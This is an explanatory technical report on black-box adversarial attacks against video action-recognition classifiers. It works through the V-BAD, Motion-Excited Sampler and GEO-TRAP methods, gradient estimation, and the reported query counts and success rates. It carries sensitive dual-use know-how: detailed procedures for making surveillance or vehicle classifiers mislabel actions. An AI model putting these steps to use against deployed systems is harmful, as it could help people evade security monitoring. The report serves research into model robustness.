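# Black-box adversarial attacks on video action recognition, and the risks for surveillance and autonomous vehicles

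## What is a black-box attack on a video classifier?

Action recognition is the task of labeling what happens in a video, such as running, falling, or two people fighting. A video classifier is a model that does this. It takes one short clip at a time, often 16 to 64 frames, and returns a label, usually with a probability. An attacker can make the model return a wrong label by changing the clip slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does this without access to the model's parameters, using only its outputs or a different model.

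Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, presented what they believed was the first black-box attack on video. In their opening example, the model under attack, or target model, labelled a clip of bowling "Bowling". After they added a perturbation, a change to the pixel values, the same model labelled the clip "WritingOnBoard", a wrong label they had chosen in advance. In their experiments no pixel value changed by more than 5 per cent of the brightness range, so a person watching the altered clip would still see bowling. To find the perturbation, they repeatedly submitted altered clips to the model and noted the top label and its probability each time. One such submission, together with the answer, is a query, and an attack of this kind typically takes tens of thousands of queries.

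### The clip as an array of numbers

The model receives an array with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour. Each entry is the brightness of red, green or blue at one point in one frame. A common frame size is 224 by 224 pixels; *PKS⁴* (2026), which proposes video models that need less computation, uses it with 8 or 32 frames per clip. At 32 frames the array holds 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 4,816,896 values, against 150,528 for a single colour image of the same size. An attacker can alter any value in the array, which gives them many options but also makes it harder to find out by trial which alterations matter.

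The array differs from what a camera records because software first selects frames and shrinks them. Jiang and colleagues define their attack on the array itself, after those steps, which puts them in an easier position than most real attackers would be in.

### The models under attack

The oldest design that still appears in attack papers joins an image network to a recurrent network, usually an LSTM. The image network condenses each frame into a list of features, and the recurrent network processes the lists in order while keeping a running memory. Convolutional networks instead slide small filters over the picture. C3D extends those filters in time, so that each covers a patch of the picture across several successive frames and can respond to motion directly. I3D creates its three-dimensional filters by inflating the two-dimensional filters of an image network, which makes training easier.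 SlowFast runs two convolutional branches over the same clip, one on a few frames, mainly for appearance, and one on many frames, for motion.

Video transformers cut the clip into small blocks, called tokens, and compute how strongly the tokens should influence one another across space and time. Most self-supervised backbones are also transformers, but they are trained differently. VideoMAE is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled 16-frame snippets. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. A small classifier on top, trained on labelled clips, then recognises the actions. The multi-frame training seems to matter. *Towards Mitigating Modality Bias in Vision-Language Models for Temporal Action Localization* (2026) reports that a system for finding actions in long videos did far better with VideoMAE than with an encoder that processes frames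 singly, though the single-frame encoder also lacked training on action videos.

Video-language models answer questions about a video in words. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Molmo2, in which a vision transformer processes sampled frames and a connector passes the result to a language model. The sampling can be sparse. Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT models one frame per second, so a perturbation confined to the frames in between would not have reached the models.

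Video classifiers have become much more accurate. *Video Understanding by Design*, a 2025 survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, lists accuracies on Kinetics-400, a standard test with 400 action classes, of 71.1 per cent for I3D on colour frames, 79.8 for SlowFast, 84.9 for the transformer ViViT, 90.0 for VideoMAE V2 and 92.1 for InternVideo2, a large model pretrained on video and language. The labels in that test are coarse, and models still make many mistakes on finer distinctions, even without an attacker. When Yadav and colleagues asked models to pick a specialised action from four similar ones, such as one figure-skating jump among others, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.9 per cent and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.0.

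As of 2026, the current families of video models are self-supervised backbones and video-language models. *Human-JEPA* (2026) starts from V-JEPA 2.1, and *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 as baselines. Jiang and colleagues attacked an I3D and a recurrent model. Later work added transformers, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) reports attacks on VideoMAE-based systems and commercial video-language models. Much of the evidence on black-box video attacks therefore concerns designs that no longer lead the field. These older designs may well remain in installed systems, but finding out how many do would require market data, which laboratory papers don't provide.

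### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the array, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label that the target model returns. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as x, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. Jiang and colleagues allowed 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little under 13 steps out of 255. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker can alter all 4.8 million at once. It is only a rough proxy for whether a viewer would notice the changes.

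A label is awkward to optimise because it stays the same until it suddenly flips, so attackers work on a quantity that changes smoothly. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim as minimising the probability that the target model gives to the correct label, subject to the budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label raises that label's probability instead.

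The efficient way to do either is to follow the gradient, which gives, for each value in the clip, the rate at which the probability would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the entire gradient in a single backward pass through the network. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

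Without the model's parameters, an attacker cannot calculate the gradient directly. The attacker could in principle reconstruct it by changing one input value at a time and querying the model to measure the effect, but a single gradient for the 32-frame clip would take over 4.8 million queries. An attack needs many gradients, and Jiang and colleagues stopped each attack at 300,000 queries, which would cover about 6 per cent of one. Practical black-box attacks use rough estimates from far fewer queries, or the gradient of another model.

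### What the attacker can see and change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine learning system, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge, who may still be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are classified mainly by what the target model returns to the attacker, and the names of the categories vary from paper to paper.

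| What the attacker gets from the target model | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Label with probabilities or scores | Score-based attack | Partial-information attack (when only some scores come back) |
| Final decision only | Label-only attack | Hard-label attack, decision-based attack |
| No answers at all | Transfer attack | Transfer-based attack |

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they have full access to, then uses it against the target model in the hope that it works there too. Some methods also use a few queries to the target model to check or refine the transferred perturbation. Gupta and colleagues regard label-only access as more realistic than score-based access, since remotely hosted models often don't return full scores.

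They also doubt that many published attacks are as black-box as claimed. Many transfer attacks use a surrogate trained on the same dataset and label list as the target, which assumes that the attacker knows both. Many query attacks set no limit on queries, and with enough of them an attacker could in theory reconstruct the distribution of the training data. The complaint about surrogates seems right, and NIST would classify an attacker who holds data distributed like the training set as grey-box. Still, this report follows most video papers in calling an attack black-box if it has no access to the target model's parameters or gradients.

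Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Against an I3D model on the UCF-101 dataset, Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 3,642 queries for an untargeted attack and 60,687 for a targeted one. Many practical goals would lie between the two. For example, someone who wants a fight to go unnoticed gains nothing if the label changes from "fighting" to "robbery", but any harmless label would do.

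Attacks also differ in where the attacker makes the change. Most experiments alter a stored clip, which assumes that the attacker can write to the file or submit their own clips. Altering a live stream is harder because the attacker doesn't know where the model will cut one clip from the next. Gupta and colleagues mention a white-box attack designed to work despite this misalignment. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera without touching the data. One published idea is to flicker the lights. NIST points out that a physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and within the limits of the camera.

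Even within a single system, it matters where the attacker alters the data. Some action recognisers first extract the positions of a person's joints, then classify the action from how the joints move. Black-box attacks on these systems have commonly altered the joint positions directly, which an outsider could rarely do. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) describes an attack that alters the video frames before the system extracts the joint positions, and notes that attacks on video have been studied less than attacks on images.

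### Datasets and measures

Three public datasets recur in attack papers. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, including sports and playing musical instruments. HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips of facial and body movements in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with about 240,000 training clips of about ten seconds each. All three were still standard benchmarks in 2026, for example in *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026). Two other datasets come up later in this report. Jester consists of short recordings of hand gestures made in front of a camera. UCF-Crime collects surveillance footage, and researchers use it mainly for video anomaly detection, which means scoring footage for unusual events such as assaults or accidents. Of the five, UCF-Crime is the closest to what a security camera normally records, since the others consist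 mostly of short clips cut around a single action.

The main measure is the success rate, which is the share of test clips the target model had labelled correctly that the attack makes it mislabel in the way the attacker wanted. Counting only those clips is sensible, but the rate then doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. The recurrent model that Jiang and colleagues attacked labelled only 44.38 per cent of HMDB-51 test clips correctly, so a success rate of 100 per cent on that dataset applies only to that minority. The samples can also be small. Jiang and colleagues drew one clip per class, or 51 clips for HMDB-51, so each clip changes the success rate by about two percentage points.

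The second measure is the average number of queries. It shows how much work an attack takes and, to some extent, how likely it is to be discovered, since a service can notice an account that submits thousands of near-identical clips. The average can mislead because it usually leaves out failed attacks. On 20 classes of UCF-101, one variant of the attack by Jiang and colleagues averaged 51,786 queries with a success rate of 70 per cent, while another averaged 107,499 with a success rate of 95 per cent. Each failed attack ran to the limit of 300,000 queries. Including these raises the averages to about 126,000 for the first variant and 117,000 for the second, so the first used more queries per attempt.

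## Why can a barely visible change alter the predicted action?

A video model computes its answer from millions of pixel values, and many tiny changes to those values can add up to a large change in the answer if they all push it the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it applies almost unchanged to video.

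### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the products to get a score for a label:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker lowers the score most by subtracting ε from each value with a positive weight and adding ε to each value with a negative weight. The score then falls by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of input values. This fall grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε.

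The 32-frame clip described earlier has about 4.8 million values. If ε = 8/255 and the average absolute weight is 0.00001, a figure chosen only for illustration, the score falls by about 1.5. Suppose there are only two labels and the score is the log-odds of the correct one. A fall of 1.5 would then cut the correct label's probability from 70 per cent to about 34 per cent, and the model would predict the other label. If the probability started above roughly 82 per cent, the prediction would not change.

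If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical change in the score is then εm√n, or about 0.0007, if all the weights have the same size. The 70 per cent probability would change by less than 0.02 percentage points. The aligned perturbation changes the score about 2,200 times as much as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount. This would explain how a model can classify a video correctly despite ordinary camera noise but fail against an equally faint aligned perturbation. A black-box attacker does not have the list of signs needed to align the perturbation.

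The calculation is exact for a classifier this simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, though people can still read the digits. For deep networks, which are not weighted sums, they used the gradient in place of the weights. They hypothesised that these networks are close enough to linear for this to work, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. With the same limit on brightness changes, one step along the signs of the gradient made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits.

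The linear approximation is limited because a deep network's gradient changes with the input, so an alteration that lowers the score at first may raise it later. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave on the line between an image and its adversarial version. The response changed slope more often along that line than in a random direction, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear argument. The result rules out strict linearity near an image, but a function with many small changes in slope can still fall steadily. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen one network's scores change in nearly straight lines as they increased ε, and they didn't claim that linearity explains every mistake. The changes in slope are one reason white-box attacks recompute the gradient after every small step.

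### What the time dimension adds

A 32-frame clip has 32 times as many values as a single frame. If the weights were the same size, the aligned perturbation would lower the score by 1.5 for the clip and 0.047 for the frame. But a model with more inputs can give each one less weight. If the clip model's weights were 32 times smaller, the perturbation would lower both scores by the same amount. The extra values therefore make a video model easier to attack only if training doesn't fully offset them with smaller weights.

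Many video models compute features for each frame, or each short group of frames, and then average them over the clip. Altering one frame in 32 affects only 1/32 of that average, but an attacker who alters every frame can push all the features the same way, so averaging offers no protection. *VidDoS* (2026), which describes a denial-of-service attack on video-language models, argues however that these models skip and merge enough frames to dilute faint noise spread over the whole picture, and its main attack uses a concentrated patch instead.

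Recurrent models have a different weakness. Their running memory can carry an error from an early frame into later ones, changing how the model processes frames that are themselves unaltered.

### How few frames are enough?

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, made a white-box attack on recurrent models using 40-frame clips from UCF-101. The method penalises the total size of the perturbation so as to favour leaving whole frames unchanged, and the researchers could also restrict it to the first few frames. Altering the first 8 frames fooled the model on every clip. The success rate was 91.8 per cent with 4 frames and 59.7 per cent with one. The fewer frames they altered, the larger the changes had to be, and the average change they reported was about 28 times as large for one altered frame as for all 40.

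These models label each frame as they go, and after an attack on the first 8 frames, the errors did carry forward to later, unaltered frames. The effect can fade, as in one of the four examples that Wei and colleagues show, where the last 4 frames regained their correct labels. The attack also works without memory. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with simple averaging and altered the first 20 frames, they still fooled the model on 87.3 per cent of clips, compared with 95.2 to 100 per cent for the recurrent versions.

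Convolutional models have no such running memory, but altering a single frame can fool them too. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) attacked three convolutional models, I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, on 4,000 Kinetics-400 clips, ten for each class. The attack, again white-box, used 30 small gradient steps to alter one frame of 32, always the one to which the model was most sensitive.

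| Target model | Success rate at ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

These rates are much higher than the illustrative weights above would suggest. At ε = 2/255, changing one frame with an average weight of 0.00001 could lower the score by only 0.012, and lowering it by 1.5 would require weights nearly 130 times as large. Real models are probably far more sensitive to some frames than evenly spread weights would allow.

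Hwang and colleagues traced this sensitivity to the design of the networks. In I3D, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than its neighbours. The model's first layer processes five successive frames with average weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame outweighs the other four together. The layer moves forward two frames at a time, and the next layer keeps only every second result. One frame in four therefore dominates what the rest of the network receives. SlowFast also had a vulnerable frame in every four, and these were the frames that both of its branches use. The early layers of ir-CSN treat all frames alike, and its vulnerability was much more even. At ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded on at least 75.4 per cent of clips whichever frame the researchers altered.

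A single altered frame is on screen for 33 to 40 milliseconds. Fifteen people watched pairs of original and attacked videos and said whether they noticed a difference. They reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical videos, although they could often spot the larger perturbations when they saw the frame as a still. The test used only four source videos, but the result is believable given how briefly the frame appears.

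The researchers also prepared one fixed perturbation in advance for live streams with unknown clip boundaries. They inserted it into 4 of every 32 frames, spaced so that one of the four would always land on a vulnerable position. When computed from 1,000 videos, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against I3D and SlowFast. The perturbation budgets were 32/255 to 64/255, well above those in the viewing test, so viewers may notice it.

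Both attacks relied on the model's gradients, but finding the vulnerable frames doesn't require gradients. Hwang and colleagues identified these frames by adding random noise to one frame at a time in 100 clips, which suggests that an outsider could find them by querying the model.

It is less clear whether video transformers share the weakness. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 video models, many of them transformers, on 100 Kinetics-400 videos. Averaged over several attacks, the success rate was 66.1 per cent for the transformer TimeSformer and 69.1 for VideoMAE. Convolutional models fell on both sides of these, with 54.9 for TSM and 76.9 for R(2+1)D. TAdaFormer had the lowest rate, at 49.5 per cent. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence over time matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. That would fit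 the findings on I3D and SlowFast, but the models also differ in training and size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. None of the benchmark's 14 attacks is limited to a few frames. The attack on self-supervised models in *From Pretrain to Pain* includes a term that drives apart the features of neighbouring frames, but it does so across the entire clip. In a transformer, one altered frame could influence every token through attention, or the remaining frames could outweigh it, and only a direct test would show which happens.

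### Labels that need no motion

A single frame of bowling usually shows a lane and pins, and a frame of swimming shows a pool, so a model could label many such clips from objects or background without following any movement. Plinskiy and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that models do this. TSN, which scores frames separately and then averages the scores, labelled 67.8 per cent of the unaltered Kinetics-400 videos correctly, more than several models that process frames together. The best model reached 86.7 per cent, so motion or better training still helps.

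The same benchmark includes a defence that shuffles the order of frames. Under one attack that mostly failed, average accuracy across the models was 67.0 per cent without shuffling and 67.2 per cent with it. If the models had depended heavily on the order of events, shuffling should have lowered their accuracy, though this inference is weaker if the defence moves frames only a short way. Neither result shows whether the models rely more on objects or on the background. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) assumed that models rely mainly on foreground objects, and rewarded their attack for finding them.

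When a model relies on appearance, an attacker can change its prediction by altering what the frames seem to show, without imitating a different movement. Methods developed for images also become more useful, and Jiang and colleagues take their starting directions from image models. Altering one frame of a bowling video may not work, however, because the lane and pins remain visible in all the others. Relying on appearance also doesn't necessarily make a model vulnerable to tiny changes. A model that recognises bowling by the lane would be wrong about someone miming a throw in an office, but this is an ordinary error that occurs without any perturbation. A model that relied entirely on motion could still be vulnerable, since the linear argument applies to any score that adds up many inputs.

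### Are the perturbations real evidence for the wrong label?

The linear argument explains how small changes accumulate, but not why a network's weights point in directions that look meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these directions carry real information about the label. It defines a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry an animal looks. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which for two classes coded as +1 and −1 means that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation, and fragile if it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns fragile features too, and an attacker can then reverse their correlation with the label.

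Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images with apparently wrong labels. They took an image, say of a dog, chose another class at random, say cat, and added a small perturbation that made an existing network classify the image as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3 per cent of normal test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9 per cent on a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks with ordinary training scored 95.3 and 96.6 per cent. The visible content of the altered images had almost no connection with their labels, so the new network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in normal images of the labelled class.

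Both accounts are consistent with aligned perturbations beating random noise and with perturbations working on more than one model. The relabelling result supports the fragile-features account, because a network could learn nothing about normal cats from perturbations that merely exploited a quirk of another network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way became considerably more resistant. The number of inputs was the same, so high dimension and near-linear components can't be the whole explanation. The two accounts are still compatible, because training could put weight on a fragile pattern that is predictive, and the linear sum would then explain why such small changes can reverse it.

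Fragile features don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a new network learns nothing useful from some perturbations, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are, arguing that useful features should support good general representations by themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien these features are to people, hypothesising that many respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers.

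All of this evidence comes from still images. In the one-frame results for video, the data alone can't explain which frames are vulnerable. I3D and SlowFast classify the same Kinetics-400 actions, but their vulnerable frames fall at different positions, which match the way each network samples time. The architecture therefore affects which frame an attacker should alter, though a fragile pattern in the data may determine what they should add to it.

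## How can an attacker find a perturbation from the scores alone?

An attacker without the model's parameters can't compute which way to change each pixel value, but every query that returns a score gives some information about the right direction. Score-based attacks differ mainly in how much information they get from each query.

### Estimating slopes by trial

The slow method described earlier, which changes one input value at a time, is called finite differences. Testing each value in both directions makes the method more accurate but doubles the number of queries, to 9.6 million for the 32-frame clip.

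Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, which holds one random number for every value, and queries the clip twice, first with a small multiple of u added and then with the same multiple subtracted. The difference between the two scores gives the slope of the score along u. The attacker multiplies u by this slope, repeats the procedure with m random directions in all, and averages the results:

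ĝ = (1/m) Σₖ uₖ [s(x + σuₖ) − s(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ.

Here s is the score, σ sets the size of the test change, and ĝ is the estimate of the gradient.

Suppose an attacker has divided a clip into three patches and controls one weight for each. The score is the probability of the correct label, which starts at 0.50. The true slopes for the three weights are (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), but the attacker doesn't know this. With σ = 0.1 and two directions, the four queries give:

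| Direction u | Score with 0.1u added | Score with 0.1u subtracted | Slope along u | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, −1) | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.40 | (0.40, 0.20, −0.40) |
| (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 0.555 | 0.445 | 0.55 | (0.275, −0.55, 0.275) |

The average of the last column is (0.34, −0.18, −0.06). The first two signs are right, but the third is wrong. The error comes mostly from the first patch, whose slope is six times as large as the third's. Those two patches moved opposite ways in the first direction, so the estimate for the third patch includes part of the first patch's effect. Such errors cancel over many random directions. Even this rough estimate is useful, because an attacker who moves each weight by 0.1 according to these signs lowers the probability by 0.07, compared with 0.09 if all three signs were right.

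With only three weights, random directions are inefficient, because one query for the unaltered clip and one for each patch would give all three slopes exactly, as long as the score responds linearly. Random directions help when there are thousands of weights and the attacker can make only a few dozen queries before taking a step. Jiang and colleagues compared the two estimators on 20 classes of UCF-101, with a similar number of queries per step. The attack succeeded on all clips with NES and on 70 per cent with finite differences.

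### V-BAD, step by step

V-BAD, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, estimates a weight for each patch of the clip instead of a slope for each pixel value. It repeats the following steps until the label changes or the queries run out.

1. The attacker runs a white-box attack on three public image classifiers, using each frame as a separate picture. This gives a starting direction, which is +1 or −1 for every pixel value. In an untargeted attack, the direction pushes the image models' internal features towards those of random noise. In a targeted attack, it pushes them towards the features of a video from the target class.
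2. The attacker cuts each frame into an 8 by 8 grid, which makes 64 patches per frame and 2,048 for a 32-frame clip.
3. Using NES, the attacker estimates how the target model's score responds to a weight on each patch. This takes 24 random directions, each added and subtracted, and therefore 48 queries.
4. The attacker multiplies the starting direction in each patch by the estimated weight and joins the patches together again.
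5. The attacker moves every pixel value a small step up or down, according to the sign of the result, and trims any value that is now more than ε from the original.

The target model returns a probability only for its top label, so a targeted attacker can't see the probability of "WritingOnBoard" while "Bowling" is on top. The attacker instead starts with a different clip that the model already labels "WritingOnBoard" and gradually changes it to resemble the bowling clip, keeping "WritingOnBoard" on top throughout. The attack succeeds once every pixel value is within ε of its counterpart in the bowling clip.

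The test changes in step 3 are at most about a thousandth of the brightness range in the untargeted attack and about a millionth in the targeted one. Ordinary video files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about four thousandths, so saving the video in one would round most of these changes away. The attack as published therefore needs a system that accepts arrays of decimal numbers. An attacker who could submit only ordinary files would have to use larger test changes.

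### Why weighting patches estimates a projection

Write g for the true gradient and u₁, …, u_M for the starting directions in the M patches. Each u is zero outside its own patch, and the attacker scales it to length 1. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to the weight on patch m is the dot product uₘ·g. If the attacker knew these slopes exactly, step 4 would produce

ĝ = (u₁·g)u₁ + (u₂·g)u₂ + … + (u_M·g)u_M.

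The patches don't overlap, so their directions are perpendicular, and this sum is the projection of g onto the space they span. The projection is the closest vector to the true gradient that the attacker can build by weighting the patches. The attacker has 2,048 numbers to estimate instead of 4.8 million, but loses any part of the gradient that a weighted sum of the patches can't reproduce.

The starting directions determine how much of the gradient the estimate loses. For example, if a patch has two pixel values with true slopes 3 and 1, a starting direction that raises both equally gives the projection (2, 2), which has 89 per cent of the gradient's length. A direction that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount gives (1, −1), which has 45 per cent of the length and the wrong sign for the second value. A direction that lowers both equally also gives (2, 2), because its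 estimated weight is negative, which reverses the direction.

Jiang and colleagues found that the starting directions from image models pointed, on average, very slightly against the true gradient, which they attribute to the gap between image and video models. These directions still worked best. On the 20 UCF-101 classes, V-BAD succeeded on every clip, with an average of 49,797 queries using three image models and 57,361 using one. With random starting directions, it needed an average of 107,499 queries and failed on one clip. The image-model directions may work because negative weights can reverse a patch, so a starting direction needs only to match the gradient's pattern within each patch, or its reverse. The shape of the patches also matters, since the average rose to 77,881 queries when the researchers replaced the square patches with random sets of pixels.

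### What V-BAD achieved

The table shows V-BAD's results from the main experiments, at ε = 0.05. Each entry gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Target model and dataset | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 3,642 (100%) | 60,687 (98%) |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 1,152 (100%) | 34,260 (97%) |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 (100%) | 54,528 (100%) |
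| Recurrent, UCF-101 | 784 (100%) | 84,294 (93%) |
| Recurrent, HMDB-51 | 197 (100%) | 44,944 (98%) |
| Recurrent, Kinetics-400 | 293 (100%) | 70,897 (97%) |

The 197 queries for the recurrent model on HMDB-51 allow only about four steps. That model was also the least accurate before the attack, and a model that is barely right about a clip is presumably easy to push into some error. Targeted attacks on it, however, took more queries than those on I3D. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that gives every pixel value its own weight. Against I3D on UCF-101, it needed 11,571 queries for an untargeted attack and 104,986 for a targeted one, so the patches and better starting directions together reduced the number of queries by 69 and 42 per cent respectively.

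### Why a poor estimate is good enough

Jiang and colleagues measured how closely V-BAD's estimates matched the true gradient on 50 UCF-101 videos. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0047, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

V-BAD's estimate is still much better than a random guess. Two random directions in a space of 4.8 million dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,816,896, or 0.0005, and it is as often negative as positive. The estimate's similarity to the gradient is about ten times as large, and it is positive on average.

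The attacker also takes many steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, they partly cancel, while the small correct component keeps adding up. The similarity of the accumulated perturbation then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The average untargeted attack on I3D uses 3,642 queries, enough for about 75 steps, which would raise the similarity from 0.0047 to about 0.04. If the score is nearly linear, such a perturbation has about 4 per cent of the effect of a perfectly aligned one of the same size, but 90 times the effect of random noise. That can easily be enough, because a perfectly aligned perturbation is far stronger than an attacker needs. In the one-frame experiments described earlier, a white-box attack fooled I3D on 83 per cent of clips by changing a single frame by at most 2/255, whereas V-BAD is allowed to change every frame by up to 13/255.

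The same reasoning explains the pixel-by-pixel version's result. It uses 48 random directions per step, so its similarity should be about √(48/4,816,896), or 0.0032, close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured. V-BAD reached 0.0047 with half as many directions.

### Using motion to choose the test directions

V-BAD computes its starting directions by attacking each frame as a separate image. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead builds test directions that follow the movement in the clip. The attacker first computes a motion map, which records how far each point has moved horizontally and vertically. The map can come from optical flow, which tracks movement pixel by pixel, or from the motion vectors that compressed video files already store for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker then fills an array with random noise and uses the motion map to look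 up values in it. For example, a point that has moved by (4, 5) receives the noise value at position (4, 5). Points with the same movement therefore receive the same noise, so the test direction consists of coherent regions.

The attack also uses its queries differently. V-BAD begins a new estimate at every step, whereas the Motion-Excited Sampler keeps a running estimate g and corrects it with two queries at a time. If r is the motion-shaped noise, L the quantity the attacker wants to lower, and a, δ and η small constants, the update is

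g ← g + η r [L(x + a(g + δr)) − L(x + a(g − δr))] / aδ.

If adding the noise raises L more than subtracting it does, the running estimate shifts towards the noise; otherwise it shifts away. The attacker then moves every pixel value a small step against the sign of g and uses a third query to check whether the label has changed. Each step takes three queries, compared with at least 48 for V-BAD.

In the standard version, L is the difference between the raw scores of the top label and the runner-up. The attacker therefore needs the scores of at least two labels, which is more than V-BAD requires. The choice of L affects how many queries the attack needs. On a subset of UCF-101, attacks on I3D took an average of 6,876 queries with raw scores, 13,217 with a similar measure based on probabilities, and 17,362 with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

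For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.03 and the limit to 60,000 queries, and counted each failed attack as 60,000. Against I3D on UCF-101, their method averaged 4,748 queries with motion vectors and 6,101 with optical flow. V-BAD averaged 8,819 in the same test, compared with 3,642 in its own paper. V-BAD failed on three of the 101 clips, but this explains only part of the difference, since its successful attacks averaged about 7,250 queries. The smaller ε probably explains much of the rest.

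To test whether motion caused the improvement, Zhang and colleagues replaced the motion maps with artificial ones that marked the same moving pixels but gave them arbitrary movements. On the UCF-101 subset, the average number of queries for I3D rose from 6,876 to between 11,000 and 14,000. They conclude that the pattern of movement is the key factor. The test doesn't fully establish this, because the artificial maps also broke up the coherent regions, and V-BAD had already shown that grouping neighbouring pixels saves queries. A comparison with random blocks that ignored the motion would have separated the two explanations.

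### One noise frame, moved at random

Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, replaced the video's own motion with simple invented motions. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, draws a single frame of random noise, then three random numbers for each frame of the clip. Two of these numbers shift the noise horizontally and vertically, and the third enlarges or shrinks it. The test direction is the resulting noise pattern, which moves and changes size during the clip. The rest of the attack, including the two-query update, follows Zhang and colleagues.

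For a clip with T frames of height H and width W in C colour channels, this reduces the number of values the attacker draws for each test direction from T × H × W × C to H × W × C + T × D, where D is the number of motion parameters per frame. With D = 3, the number for the 32-frame clip falls from 4,816,896 to 150,624. Li and colleagues also tried more flexible motions with rotation and skew, which use four or six parameters, but these tended to need more queries.

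GEO-TRAP was tested with ε = 10/255 on four convolutional models, including TPN, a temporal pyramid network. Untargeted attacks were limited to 60,000 queries and targeted ones to 200,000. The averages include failed attacks.

| Target model | UCF-101, untargeted | UCF-101, targeted | Jester, untargeted | Jester, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 11,490 (86.2%) | 71,820 (85.8%) | 1,602 (100%) | 6,198 (100%) |
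| SlowFast | 1,547 (98.8%) | 21,878 (95.0%) | 521 (100%) | 7,788 (100%) |
| TPN | 17,716 (76.1%) | 141,629 (40.0%) | 3,315 (92.4%) | 41,294 (92.6%) |
| I3D | 4,887 (97.4%) | 76,708 (74.6%) | 1,599 (100%) | 19,542 (98.2%) |

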